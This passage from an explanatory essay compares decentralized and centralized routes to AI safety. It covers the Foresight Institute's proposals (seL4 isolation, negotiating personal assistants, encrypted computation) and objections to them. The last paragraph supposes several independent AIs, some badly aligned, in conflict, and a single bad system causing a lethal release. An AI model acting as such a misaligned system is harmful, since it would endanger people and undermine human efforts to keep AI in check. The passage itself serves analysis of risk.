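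Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may create some of the people who want to destroy civilization. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A fictional example isn't evidence of how often this happens, but if he is right, a guardian that relied on harsh surveillance would create some of the enemies it was supposed to catch.

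### Secure systems without a centre

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, wants to use technology to make a decentralized world safer. It offers grants of 3 to 5 million dollars a year for work on secure AI and neurotechnology. It argues that a single AI could stagnate, become corrupt or fail everywhere at once, and that people have examined these dangers much less closely than those of many competing AIs.

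One of its models is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which is mathematically proven to keep programs apart. Each program can use only what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't gain control of the rest. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being hacked. If any breach gives control of everything, the attacker has about a 40 percent chance of success. If the attacker has to break into three particular parts, the chance is 1 in 8,000.

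The institute also favours personal AI assistants that negotiate on their owners' behalf. They could find partners, agree on terms and check each other's programs to see whether the other side would keep the agreement. Large groups might then solve coordination problems that normally seem to require a central authority. Other projects include encryption that protects private data while an AI uses it, forecasting programs that warn of dangers, and specialized scientific AIs that are less able to act on their own than general ones.

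These proposals face objections from both sides of the larger dispute. Bostrom's argument for surveillance implies that strong privacy would protect terrorists as well as dissidents. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment suggests that companies might abandon specialized AIs if general ones earned more. Tools that make promises credible would also make threats credible. Computing on encrypted data is also still too slow for the largest AI systems.

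Having more independent AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is good and that at least one is bad. If each of five has a 70 percent chance of being well aligned, the chance that at least one is well aligned is 99.8 percent, and the chance that at least one is not is 83 percent. People could side with the good AIs in a conflict, and this might decide the outcome if the two sides were about equally strong. Siding with them would not help against a lethal release, which takes only one bad system.
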